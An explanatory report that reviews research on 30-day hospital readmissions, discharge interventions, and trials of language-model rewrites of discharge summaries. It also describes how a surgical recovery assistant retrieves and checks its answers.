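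In Massachusetts, 16.0% of adult hospital stays in 2023 led to an unplanned readmission, according to *Hospital-Wide Adult All-Payer Readmissions In Massachusetts* (2024) from CHIA, the state's health data agency. CHIA found similar rates in earlier years. *Hospital-Level Nurse Communication and 30-Day Readmission in United States Acute Care Hospitals* reports an average of about 15% for Medicare patients across 2,844 US hospitals. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality counted 3.8 million adult readmissions in 2018, at an average cost of $15,200 each (*Adult Hospital Readmissions in 2018*, 2022).

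### Why patients go back

Patients often return because their illness gets worse or they develop a new one. In *Modern Perspectives on 30-Day Hospital Readmission Reviews*, a 2026 case review, doctors judged 72% of readmissions not preventable. The main reasons were disease progression (23%) and new, unrelated conditions (21%).

Medicines cause a smaller but still large share of returns. *Medication-Related Hospital Readmissions Within 30 Days of Discharge* attributed 181 of 1,111 readmissions (16%) to medicines and judged 72 of those, or 6.5% of all readmissions, potentially preventable. Each extra medicine change during the first stay was associated with 14% higher odds of a preventable medicine-related return. The heart failure patient had at least two such changes, a higher dose of one tablet and an end to another. *Risk factors for medication-related short-term readmissions in adults*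 gives a higher average share of 24% across 13 studies, though their results varied widely.

Patients who return to hospital after an operation usually do so because of a complication. In *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, surgical complications caused 47.7% of the returns that reviewers considered at least potentially preventable, compared with 14.2% for medicines. But the reviewers did not rate any surgical complication as "most likely preventable", their stronger category. Good wound advice can help patients get an infection treated sooner, but much of the risk is determined during the operation.

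Days in bed with broken sleep and poor appetite can also leave patients weaker than their illness alone would explain, which some doctors call post-hospital syndrome. Information may do little to help. *Educational resources alone may not be enough to improve mobility* (Lai, 2026) describes a large randomised trial that gave older patients educational material on mobility for 30 days after discharge, but their mobility did not improve.

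Other patients go back because the support they needed was missing. Auerbach, Kripalani and colleagues (2016), in *Preventability and Causes of Readmissions in a National Cohort of General Medicine*, reviewed 1,000 readmissions at 12 US academic hospitals. The follow-up appointment had been too late in 16.0% of the preventable readmissions and 5.7% of the others. Patients had needed more or different home services in 17.8% of the preventable readmissions and 7.8% of the others.

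Poverty matters too, although case reviews rarely identify it. In Massachusetts, CHIA found the highest readmission rates among patients who had both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In *Avoidable readmission in Hong Kong*, reviewers named a social factor as the main cause of only three of 246 avoidable returns. The two places differ in many ways, but hospital charts also leave out much about patients' lives. If a patient has no lift to the clinic, staff may record only that she missed the appointment. A chatbot can remind her of the appointment, but the reminder won't solve her transport problem.

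### Harm that readmission figures miss

Many patients come to harm after discharge without going back to hospital. *The Incidence and Severity of Adverse Events Affecting Patients after Discharge* (Forster, Murff and colleagues, 2003) followed 400 patients who went home from the general medical wards of one teaching hospital. A doctor phoned each patient about three weeks later, asked about symptoms in every part of the body, and combined the answers with the medical record. Two other doctors then independently judged whether medical care, rather than the illness, had caused any injury.

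They found such an injury in 76 patients, or 19%. The injury was preventable in 23 of them. In another 24 it was "ameliorable", meaning earlier or better action could have made it much less severe. Medicines caused two thirds of the injuries, most often antibiotics, followed by corticosteroids and heart and blood pressure drugs. Most injuries caused several days of symptoms, such as a rash or constipation, but 25 caused at least a temporary disability, and 12 of those were preventable.

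Only about a quarter of the injured patients were readmitted, and half used no extra health care. A hospital that counted only readmissions would have missed most of this harm.

Poor communication between hospital staff and either the patient or the primary care doctor contributed to 59% of the preventable and ameliorable injuries, or about 28 injuries among 400 patients. *A little information can go a long way in preventing drug problems*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes one case from Forster's research. A man went home on potassium supplements and spironolactone, a drug that makes the body retain potassium, without instructions to have his blood levels checked. He was back in hospital in less than two weeks. A system that read his medicine list could have warned him that he needed a blood test, though someone would still have had to order it.

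The study is more than 20 years old and comes from a single hospital. It left out patients who could not be interviewed in English or had no working phone number, and these patients may well have had more trouble with their instructions. It also included 20 injuries that began before discharge, half of which staff had already recognised and treated, so better advice at home could not have prevented all the injuries it counted.

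### How many returns are preventable?

Published estimates of the share of readmissions that are preventable range from 5% to 79%. Auerbach and colleagues judged 26.9% of their 1,000 readmissions potentially preventable. Carl van Walraven's team studied 11 Ontario hospitals and judged 16% of urgent readmissions potentially preventable, according to Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *New research shows most urgent hospital readmissions are hard to avoid* (2011). Reviewers in the Hong Kong study put the share at 40.8%, and *Preventability of unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge* reported 13% at a single hospital.

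Hospitals differ, but so do the reviewers and their instructions. To call a return preventable, a reviewer has to imagine what would have happened with better care. Suppose the heart failure patient comes back breathless on day 12 after taking ibuprofen for her knee. One doctor may decide that a warning about ibuprofen would have kept her at home, while another may look at her heart scan and decide that she would have been back by day 20 anyway.

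Whether a reviewer calls a return preventable also depends on the standard of comparison. Auerbach's team told reviewers to imagine an ideal health system, even if their own hospital fell short of it, and to count a return as preventable if the chance that it could have been prevented was even slightly above 50%. If a patient came back because she could not get a clinic appointment, her return counted as preventable, since an ideal system would have found her one. A reviewer who compared her care with that of an ordinary hospital might have disagreed. Reviewers who interview patients will also hear about problems that were never recorded in the chart.

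Doctors disagree about which readmissions were avoidable, even when they review the same cases with the same instructions. In *Incidence of Avoidable 30-Day Readmissions Following Hospitalization for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in France*, four reviewers independently assessed each of 108 unplanned returns. All four agreed on only 51, judging 50 unavoidable and one avoidable. The researchers used a statistical model to combine the opinions and estimated that 13.9% of the returns were avoidable.

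Forster's reviewers did better, agreeing on preventability in 82% of cases. Their kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.60, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Graham, Auerbach and colleagues (2018) found in *Preventability of Early Versus Late Hospital Readmissions in a National Cohort* that early returns were preventable more often than late ones, mainly through action in the hospital. Late returns were more likely than early ones to be preventable through care from clinics or support at home. A chatbot that patients use at home may therefore help most in the later weeks, when fewer returns are preventable.

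### What hospitals have tried

Project RED (Re-Engineered Discharge), from Boston, was one of two American programmes that shaped much of the later work. A nurse arranged each patient's follow-up, checked their medicines and went through an illustrated booklet with them, and a pharmacist phoned a few days later. In the programme's 2009 trial, these patients had fewer emergency visits and readmissions combined than patients who received ordinary care. The team also built a virtual discharge nurse, an animated character on a bedside screen that explained the booklet and asked questions to check understanding. It was built years before today's language models and followed a script. Human nurses did the teaching in the 2009 trial, so its result is not evidence that the virtual nurse works.

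Eric Coleman's Care Transitions Intervention gave older patients a coach, who met them in hospital, visited them at home and then phoned them. The coach taught them to manage their medicines, keep their own health record, arrange follow-up and recognise signs that their condition was getting worse. Coleman's 2006 trial found fewer readmissions among patients who had a coach.

#### Teaching before discharge

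*Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* (Becker, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2021) gives the most encouraging summary of the evidence. It pooled 19 randomised trials, with 3,953 patients, of medicine counselling, teaching about the disease, or techniques such as teach-back, all delivered around the time of discharge. Within 30 days, 9.1% of the patients who had the extra communication were readmitted, against 13.5% of the others. The pooled risk of readmission was 31% lower with the extra communication (95% confidence interval 16% to 44%).

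This result may be overstated, because Becker's summary table gives inconsistent figures for one Danish trial. That trial supplies 67 of the 270 readmissions in the comparison groups. The table lists these as 67 of 198 patients, which is 34%, but gives the rate as 19%. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the overall rate in the comparison groups falls from 13.5% to about 12%, and the benefit shrinks by roughly a third, though it probably doesn't disappear.

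The effect also varied by disease. Risk fell by about two thirds in patients with lung disease, but the effect in heart patients was uncertain. In one small heart failure trial, patients saw an ultrasound image of a large vein swollen with fluid and were told what it meant. Readmissions were almost identical in the two groups. In another, nurses taught patients using an interactive tablet programme that passed their questions to staff. Readmissions were 13% with the programme and 27% without it, but the trial had so few patients that chance could explain the difference.

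#### Pharmacists

A much larger trial had less encouraging results. In *Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization*, Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues (2026) randomised 6,478 hospital stays at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and a second academic hospital. The patients were 55 or older and took a median of 16 long-term medicines. Pharmacists reviewed and reconciled the medicines, taught the patient, contacted the primary care doctor and local pharmacy, and phoned after discharge. This took a median of 67 minutes per stay and cost about $101.

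Within 30 days, 25.6% of the pharmacist group had an unplanned emergency visit or hospital stay, compared with 26.4% of the usual-care group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 3.5 percentage points lower to 1.7 higher with the pharmacist, so a small benefit is still possible.

The extra pharmacist care seemed to greatly help patients who scored low on a test of medication adherence and literacy. Of these 589 patients, 18.3% of those who received the care made an unplanned return to the same hospital, against 28.8% of those who didn't. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The result is also plausible, because these patients had the most to learn.

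But staff completed the test more often for patients in the pharmacist group, apparently because they spent more time with those patients. That group had 357 patients with a recorded low score, and the other had only 245. The two low-scoring groups may therefore have differed in ways that randomisation would normally prevent. The finding is a good reason to run a trial in such patients, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is ten percentage points.

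#### Phone calls

Du, Anada and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, studied 7,091 patients from 12 hospitals in British Columbia. A nurse tried to phone some of them about 48 hours after discharge to go over instructions, medicines, symptoms and appointments. In the following week, 9.3% of the patients on the call list visited an emergency department, compared with 11.9% of the others. Readmission rates at 30 days were nearly the same, at 6.6% and 6.7%.

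The benefit appeared only in the first week, when the call group made 10.9 emergency visits per 100 patients and the comparison group made 14.8. Over the rest of the month, the call group made 16.5 and the comparison group 15.8. A single call seems to help with questions that come up in the first few days, and it may be unrealistic to expect more from it.

There are reasons to doubt even the early benefit. Each morning a researcher randomly picked up to 70 patients for the nurses to call, but on quiet days everyone went on the list, so the call group included more weekend discharges. Nurses completed the call with only 45% of the patients on their list, and those patients did no better than those they didn't reach. The authors suggest the programme may have improved care more generally, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers registered the trial three years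 after it ended, and some captions in the paper describe a retrospective cohort with different dates.

The calls did uncover problems. Nurses found at least one gap in understanding or follow-up in 40% of the completed calls.

#### Automated texts

*Automated Text Message-Based Program and Use of Acute Health Care Resources* (Bressman, Long and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest trial to an AI check-in. mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes* reports the results. The trial enrolled 4,736 patients from 30 primary care practices in Pennsylvania, all due a nurse's call within two business days. Half also received automated texts for 30 days, with decreasing frequency, asking whether they needed help. If a patient answered yes, further messages sorted the problem into a category, and the system passed more serious needs to the practice,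 whose staff phoned the patient.

Patients used the service and liked it, and it identified many needs. But 23.9% of them returned to an emergency department or hospital within 30 days, compared with 23.4% of those who had only the nurse's call. The difference was not significant at seven, 30 or 60 days.

This system had the main parts of an automated check-in, including escalation to people who knew the patient. A language model might also notice a problem that the patient did not think worth reporting, but whether that would change the result is unknown. The trial shows that high use, satisfied patients and a long list of detected needs do not prove that there were fewer emergencies.

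### Why the results conflict

The small size of the trials probably explains much of the pooled result. Becker's 19 trials averaged about 200 patients each. In one Spanish trial, three of 41 patients returned to hospital in one group and ten of 41 in the other, so chance readmissions of a few patients could have changed the result. The two largest trials in the pool found almost no difference in readmissions. Becker's team found no statistical sign that unfavourable readmission results had gone unpublished, though it did find such signs for adherence and satisfaction.

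Usual care has also improved in some places. Bressman's comparison group was offered a nurse's call, which was the treatment being tested in British Columbia. In the pharmacist trial, staff aimed to take a careful medicine history from everyone on admission, and 30% of the usual-care patients also had their medicines reconciled at discharge. These trials measured the benefit of adding help to care that was already good. The benefit might be larger at a hospital that gives patients only a printout.

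Patients often received less than the full programme. Each component reached between 42% and 73% of the pharmacist group, and contact with outside doctors and pharmacies was among the parts most often missed. Coleman's coaches visited patients at home, where they could see which medicines the patients had. Personal contact may matter as much for what the visitor can see as for its warmth, but none of these trials compared a person with a machine giving the same advice.

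Selection bias is a further problem when researchers don't randomise. *Implementation and Impact of Postdischarge Support of Cardiovascular Patients Using Text Messages* describes an Australian programme whose participants had about 10% fewer hospital stays and emergency visits over six months. The participants had chosen to join and had lower levels of some other illnesses. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but people who sign up for health messages may also be more likely to take their tablets. The same problem will affect any comparison between patients who use a health chatbot and those who don't.

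### A rough calculation of the possible benefit

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many readmissions an advice system could prevent. At the Massachusetts rate, 160 of every 1,000 adults leaving hospital have an unplanned readmission. If Auerbach's reviewers are right, about 43 of those 160 readmissions are preventable.

The number of readmissions linked to gaps in information depends on how those gaps are defined. A narrow definition uses Auerbach's finding that in 18.6% of preventable readmissions, the patient did not know whom to contact or when to go to the emergency department. A broad definition uses the 59% figure from Forster and colleagues, which includes messages that never reached the primary care doctor. That figure is only a proxy because it describes injuries, not readmissions.

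The system must then reach the patient. The nurses in British Columbia completed 45% of their calls, and a chatbot might do better or worse. Finally, the advice has to work. Nobody has measured how often it would, so the last row assumes it works half the time.

| Step | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unplanned readmissions (16.0%) | 160 | 160 |
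| Judged preventable (26.9%) | 43 | 43 |
| Turn on information (18.6% or 59%) | 8 | 25 |
| System reaches the patient (45%) | 4 | 11 |
| Advice works (assumed 50%) | 2 | 6 |

On these assumptions, the system prevents 2 to 6 readmissions per 1,000 discharges, and the readmission rate falls from 16.0% to between 15.4% and 15.8%. With the lowest and highest preventable shares from the individual studies above (13% and 40.8%), the range widens to between 1 and 9 per 1,000. A perfect system that reached every patient could prevent at most the 8 or 25 readmissions in the fourth row, if the other inputs are right.

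The analysis of 2,844 hospitals similarly found that hospitals scoring ten percentage points higher on nurse communication had about three fewer readmissions per 1,000 discharges. This is only an association, and hospitals that communicate well probably do other things well too.

Becker's 31% reduction would prevent about 50 of the 160 readmissions, more than the 43 that Auerbach's reviewers thought preventable by any means. The most likely explanation is that small trials exaggerated the benefit, since large trials found little. Reviewers may also overlook returns that good teaching would have prevented, or the patients in Becker's trials may have had more to gain than most.

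Preventing a few readmissions per 1,000 would still be worthwhile if the system were cheap and safe, but an effect that small would be very hard to detect. The pharmacist trial needed a planned sample of almost 9,800 hospital stays to detect a drop of 25 per 1,000. When the benefit is this small, a few readmissions caused by the system's errors could outweigh those it prevented.

Most of the benefit of better advice may also come from shortening milder injuries, which would not change the readmission rate much. Forster's team linked about 70 injuries per 1,000 patients to poor communication, and many of these were problems like a week of dizziness or a rash that lasted too long.

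### When going back is the right decision

Some readmissions are good care. *Readmissions at a Public Safety Net Hospital* examines 153 readmissions at a US hospital for patients with few other options. About a third were scheduled, and most of those were appropriate because the patient could wait at home for the next treatment instead of in a hospital bed. Official rates usually leave out planned returns, but they include necessary emergency ones, such as that of a patient with a new blood clot in her lung who needs to be in hospital within the hour.

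Suppose two advice systems each reduce readmissions from 160 to 150 per 1,000 patients in a month. The first detects weight gain early and sends ten heart failure patients to a clinic, where a higher dose of their water pill clears the fluid. The second advises ten breathless patients to rest because some tiredness is normal. Both systems have the same readmission rate even if some patients in the second group die at home, because those deaths aren't counted as readmissions.

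Overly cautious advice also does harm. In Auerbach's study, the factor most strongly linked to a preventable readmission was the emergency department's decision to admit someone who may not have needed a hospital bed. A system that sends every worried patient to the emergency department will lead to more people being assessed for admission, often without the information from their own doctor that would have let them go home.

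A fall in readmissions is reassuring only if deaths, emergency visits and the severity of patients' illness on arrival have not risen. Deaths are rare, so most of these trials provide little evidence about them. In Becker's pooled trials, the risk of death within 30 days was 30% lower with better communication, but the confidence interval ranged from 62% lower to 29% higher.

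## Do discharge documents rewritten by language models help patients?

Rewriting a discharge summary in plain language might help a patient understand which tablets to take and when to call. It probably has little effect on readmissions, because it doesn't arrange home visits or slow disease. Researchers have been testing rewrites by language models since 2023, mostly with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

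### How a rewrite changes the text

Hospital software takes the discharge summary from the patient's record and usually removes parts the patient does not need, such as billing codes. It then adds a prompt that specifies the reading level, length and headings, and sometimes includes a few sample rewrites. If the software sends the model a description of the hospital stay but not the medicine list, the rewrite cannot show the patient which tablets changed.

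Suppose the heart failure patient's summary contains the four instructions in the left-hand column below. A model could handle each of them differently.

| Summary | Possible rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine stopped | "Stop taking amlodipine, your old blood pressure tablet." | Clarified |
| Avoid NSAIDs | (nothing) | Omitted |
| Call same day if wt up ≥3 lb/24 h | "Keep an eye on your weight and tell your doctor if it changes." | Softened |
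| BMP 1 wk | "Have a blood test in one week. Do not eat or drink beforehand." | Added |

The amlodipine line is much better. The warning about NSAIDs, the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, is missing, so she may take some when her knee hurts. The weight advice no longer gives a number or a deadline, so a patient who gains three pounds on a Saturday could follow it and still wait for her next appointment. The instruction to fast is made up, and going without water is a bad idea for someone who is already dizzy from a higher dose of her water pill.

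These sentences are all easy to read and sound equally certain. She could notice the missing ibuprofen warning only by comparing the page with the original, which she could not follow.

### Early results

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (2024), Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 discharge summaries from NYU Langone's hospitals in New York. The originals averaged 1,520 words at an eleventh-grade reading level, and the rewrites averaged 338 words at a sixth-grade level. The average understandability score on PEMAT, a checklist for judging patient education material, rose from 13% to 81%. Two of the prompt's developers did this scoring, so the rise may be overstated.

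The researchers also asked 25 trainee doctors to check the rewrites against the originals, two doctors per summary. Of the 100 reviews, 54 rated the rewrite completely correct and 18 raised a possible safety concern. Of the 46 reviews that found an inaccuracy, 24 described an omission and only four a fabrication. One rewrite gave chest pain as the reason for admission, although the original did not mention chest pain. Another said that doctors had given the patient water pills for heart problems, which could suggest worsening heart failure, but she had only resumed her usual tablets.

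The two doctors reading the same rewrite agreed only 48% of the time on whether it was completely correct, so these counts are rough. The study also left out much of what a patient needs at home, because NYU Langone puts the patient's own tasks in separate discharge instructions, which the model did not rewrite.

*The quality and safety of using generative AI* tested an older model, GPT-3.5, by having it write patient instructions from 100 summaries in a research database. The researchers found that the model caused potentially harmful problems in 18% of cases. Fabrications appeared in 6% of cases, and 3% involved new medicines.

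Both models are now badly out of date, and their error rates are a poor guide to a current model's. But Zaretsky and colleagues blame many of the omissions on their prompt, which favoured short sentences and a single page, and a better model would still have to leave things out to meet the same page limit.

### What readers understand

Readability formulas are calculated without testing readers, so they cannot show whether anyone understood the text. In comprehension tests, people answer questions about a text they have just read, and in recall tests they answer questions again later, without the text. Patients who remember an instruction, such as to stop taking amlodipine, may still not follow it, and those who follow it may not stay well.

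A rewritten discharge letter can be easier to understand even if it scores no better on a readability index. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 341 adults recruited online were given either an invented Italian discharge letter or GPT-4's version of it. The two versions scored almost the same on an Italian readability index (49.9 for the original and 48.6 for the rewrite, where higher means easier), but the median comprehension score was 2 out of 5 with the original and 4 with the rewrite. Among people with no health care background, the median was 1 with the original and 3.5 with the rewrite. A second test with 791 medical and nursing students also favoured the rewrite, by a smaller margin.

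The rewrite did not help readers in either group find the date of the follow-up appointment. The researchers assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is not random but seems unlikely to have biased the result. A bigger weakness is that about a quarter of the online group did not finish the comprehension questions, though the share was nearly the same for both letters.

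Holderried and colleagues report the most detailed test in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*. They recruited 48 standardised patients, people trained to play patients in medical teaching. Each person read a German discharge letter about high blood pressure, diabetes or diabetic kidney disease and GPT-4's version of the same letter, in random order. They then answered questions in their own words and could look back at the letter, so the study tested comprehension rather than recall. Two doctors, who did not know which version each answer was based on, compared the answers with a list of points the patient needed to know.

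Readers fully stated 45.7% of these points after reading the rewrite, compared with 38.5% after reading the original. They missed 24.3% altogether with the rewrite and 34.8% with the original. The gain varied a lot by topic.

| Topic | Fully stated, original | Fully stated, rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
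| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

Red flags belong mainly to the last topic, where readers fully understood fewer than a third of the points even with the rewrite. More than half of readers entirely missed some points, such as what to do about symptoms of low blood sugar or why dehydration endangers the kidneys. These points require the reader to connect a symptom with an action, as the heart failure patient must when she feels dizzy on day six. Plain wording helps her find the name of a tablet, but it seems to help much less with making that connection.

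Real patients would probably do worse than the participants with both letters, because the participants were not recovering from an illness and 24 of the 38 whose education was known had a university degree.

### Readers with limited health literacy

Kumar and Engelhard (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, reported that GPT-4 rewrites of discharge summaries led to larger gains among groups that often have lower health literacy. Their team at Duke University gave each participant two original summaries and two rewrites, covering heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a serious complication of diabetes. Scores on multiple-choice questions rose by 1.2 points with the rewrites, according to 2 Minute Medicine (2026), a site that summarises medical research. Black and Hispanic participants gained more than others, as did people who reported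 less health knowledge.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A published summary of the team's talk reports a 6.1% rise in tested understanding, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.2-point rise if the test had only four questions. The larger gains may also be partly due to the scoring, because people who already answer most questions correctly have little room to improve.

A more serious problem is that only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the study, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. The researchers also recruited through an online patient portal, so every participant could already use one. The result is encouraging for people with limited health literacy who will read four discharge summaries on a screen, but it is much less informative about those who dropped out, who may be the patients who most need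 help.

The Duke team came to prefer telling the model to focus on meaning rather than only asking it for simpler words. With the meaning-based prompts, the model was more likely to define a concept and explain its consequences. This fits the Italian result, where comprehension rose although the readability score did not improve. A hospital that judges its rewriting tool only by grade level may therefore choose the wrong prompt.

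### Trials with hospital patients

Only a few researchers have given the rewrites to patients leaving hospital. In *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2026) randomised 128 patients at a hospital in Wuppertal, Germany. Half received the standard summary and half received a version written by GPT-4o and reviewed by their doctor. At discharge, the GPT-4o group scored 9.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1) on a questionnaire about patient activation, meaning a person's knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after their own health.

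This is the best evidence so far that rewrites help real patients, but the questionnaire relies on patients' own answers. The studies of comprehension at discharge showed that many people who feel sure of their discharge plan have misunderstood part of it. A clear, friendly page could raise patients' confidence more than their knowledge. Doctors also reviewed the rewrites, so the result doesn't apply to unchecked model output.

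NYU Langone Health's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, a randomised trial with 61 patients, compared standard instructions with the same instructions plus a GPT-4 version. The trial finished in May 2025, but the team does not appear to have published results. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes two more randomised trials, planned in German. They use a tool built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and a member of the study team checks each summary before the patient sees it.

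### Comparisons with documents written by doctors

Doctors write discharge summaries for other clinicians, at least in the United States, so comparing a model's rewrite with one makes the model look better than it should. The after-visit summary is a fairer comparison because doctors write it for the patient. *AI Beats Physicians After-Visit Summaries for Hospital Patients* (2026) reports such a comparison, which Milla Kviatkovsky of UC San Diego Health presented at the 2026 meeting of the Society of Hospital Medicine. Her team took 50 after-visit summaries written by doctors in 2023 and had Microsoft's Copilot and Gemma 3n, a small Google model, each write a new version from the doctor's account of the hospital stay. Five doctors scored all three versions without being told who had written them.

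The doctors' documents scored 66.1% for understandability, Copilot's 85.5% and Gemma's 87.5%. For actionability, which is how clearly a document tells the reader what to do, the doctors' scored 56.7%, Copilot's 70.9% and Gemma's 74.1%. The reviewers saw no added potential for harm in 80% of the doctors' summaries, 96% of Copilot's and 90% of Gemma's. Gemma is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so the hospital could use it without sending patient data to an outside company.

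The models were told to avoid jargon and write at a sixth-grade level, while the doctors had been writing under ordinary time pressure, so the study compares AI with current practice, not with the best a doctor can do. The reviewers may also have guessed which documents came from a model. *Provider Perspectives on Generative AI* (Han, Abdelati and colleagues, 2026) found that emergency clinicians preferred AI-written discharge instructions but could also reliably tell them from human-written ones. Kviatkovsky is now repeating the study with patients as the judges, and they may judge differently. Sonu Subudhi, a Massachusetts General Hospital doctor who reviewed the study for the medical news site Medscape, pointed out that doctors and patients often have quite different ideas of what makes a discharge summary clear.

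Researchers at Stony Brook University had GPT-5.2, a newer model, write discharge summaries for 60 long hospital stays. *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that physician reviewers preferred the AI version 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in it. Estimates of possible harm did not differ significantly between the two versions. These summaries were for the next clinician, so the study provides no direct evidence about patients. But a more complete summary would give a rewriting tool better material to work from.

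Results in working hospitals are more mixed. In a pilot at NYU Langone, trainee doctors edited AI drafts of the hospital course less than drafts by physicians, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that doctors at another site used AI text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges, and that missing details were the main remaining concern.

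The table lists what the main studies measured.

| Study | Who read or judged the text | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zaretsky and colleagues | Doctors | Readability, accuracy, completeness |
| Bert and colleagues | Online volunteers and students | Readability, comprehension |
| *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* | Standardised patients | Comprehension with the letter in view |
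| Kumar and Engelhard | Users of a patient portal | Comprehension after reading, confidence, reading time |
| *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation* | Hospital patients | Self-reported activation at discharge |
| *AI Beats Physicians After-Visit Summaries for Hospital Patients* | Doctors | Understandability, accuracy, potential for harm |
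| Spangler, on Stony Brook | Doctors | Preference, omissions, potential for harm |

None of these results shows whether patients remembered the advice a week later, took the right tablets or stayed out of hospital.

### Translation into other languages

Many patients need their instructions translated as well as simplified. In *Barriers to Patient Empowerment*, Chiu, Western and colleagues examined after-visit summaries for 230 patients at a large academic hospital. Staff had tried to provide translations into Spanish, Arabic and Rohingya, but succeeded in only 35% of cases across the languages sampled.

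None of the studies above tested translation by a language model, so their error rates for English, German or Italian rewrites can't be assumed to apply to translations. A good result in Spanish also can't be assumed to apply to Rohingya, because models have far less Rohingya text to learn from. A hospital needs a separate test for each language it plans to offer.

Small translation errors can change a dose or reverse an instruction. "Once" means eleven in Spanish, so if a translation leaves "once a day" in English, a patient could read it as eleven times a day. Dropping the "not" from "do not take amlodipine" tells the patient to take the drug. If the hospital simplifies the text before translating it, any warning lost during simplification will also be missing from the translation.

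The strongest reason to have a qualified translator review a rewrite in another language, such as Arabic, is that a nurse who doesn't read the language can't check it against the chart as she could an English one. Translating the text back into English by machine catches some mistakes, but it can miss others because the second translation may turn an odd phrase back into the English the nurse expects. A translator can compare the Arabic and English versions directly.

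Review takes time, though, and the patient may be going home this afternoon with instructions she can't read. As a reasonable compromise, the hospital could have translators approve its common warnings in advance, so the model never has to translate them. An interpreter could then go through the lines specific to the patient with her, especially medicine changes and doses, and ask her to explain them back. For patients who don't read their own language, a recording of that conversation may be more useful than any document.

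### Missing warnings in fluent text

The main objection to rewriting is that it makes omissions harder for patients to notice. A patient who sees "BMP 1 wk" at least knows that she has not understood something, and she may ask. If a clear, friendly rewrite does not mention ibuprofen, nothing prompts her to ask about it. Zaretsky and colleagues worried less about omissions than about fabrications, because patients can still read the original. But the original offers little protection when it is 1,500 words of clinical shorthand. In the Duke study, people spent about half as long on the rewrites as on the originals, and few would probably read both at home.

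Supporters of rewriting can reply that the standard documents also omit a lot. In the sample Chiu and colleagues examined, 20% of after-visit summaries had no instructions written for the individual patient. Medicine changes appeared in 68% of the instructions, but items such as diet, home monitoring and activity restrictions appeared in fewer than 7%. Surely more than 7% of those patients needed such advice, though some did not.

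This reply is a good argument against assuming that the doctor's version is safe, but it does not help a patient when the model drops a warning that was in the original. In the German study, GPT-4 left out five of the 72 key points, and the researchers excluded those five from their main analysis. If readers of the rewrite could state none of the five, and readers of the original stated them as often as the other points, the rewrite's advantage would fall from about seven percentage points to about four. The researchers also found the same overall pattern when they analysed all 72 points.

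Readers still understood more on average, but an average counts every point equally, and one lost warning about breathlessness could matter more than several better-understood facts about diet. Readers found the advice on preventing complications hardest, and earlier work by the same German group found that GPT-4 also had more trouble rewriting that advice than the other topics.

A faithful rewrite will lack any warning that was missing from the original. A hospital could let the model fill such gaps from general medical knowledge, for example by telling every heart failure patient to weigh themselves each morning. That would often help, but the model could also add unnecessary instructions, such as fasting before a blood test that doesn't require it. It is safer for clinicians to write the standard warnings for each condition once and for the software to insert them word for word. The model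 can then explain the rest of the stay in plain language, and a reviewer can check the medicine changes and any patient-specific warnings line by line against the original.

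## How good are language models at answering questions and checking on patients at home?

Written discharge instructions can't respond to what happens after the patient gets home. If the heart failure patient feels dizzy on day six, she can ask a chatbot about it. But if she has gained three pounds and thinks nothing of it, she won't ask, so a system can help her only by asking about her weight, as an automated check-in is meant to do.

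Researchers know much more about how well language models answer patients' questions than about how well they check on patients, probably because answering is easier to test. They can send the same list of questions to several chatbots and ask doctors to grade the replies. A clinician could also find a bad answer in the text later and correct it, but if a check-in skips the question about weight, the conversation looks uneventful.

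### How a retrieval-augmented assistant answers

AIVA (AI Virtual Assistant) is a Mayo Clinic system for people recovering from surgery. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes how it answers questions.

1. Before any patient uses it, physicians prepare handouts on 20 common recovery topics, based on guidelines, hospital protocols and published research. Software cuts the handouts into passages of about 500 characters and converts each passage into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
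2. When a patient asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the ten passages with the closest numbers. "When can I shower?" can therefore match a passage about bathing and keeping a wound dry.
3. The software ranks the ten passages again, this time also counting shared keywords, and keeps the best three.
4. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the question, the three passages and an instruction to act as a postoperative care assistant. It drafts an answer.
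5. One check compares every sentence of the draft with the passages, and another looks for invented numbers. The patient sees the answer only if it passes both.

Separate filters decline non-medical questions and give a fixed response to possible emergencies.

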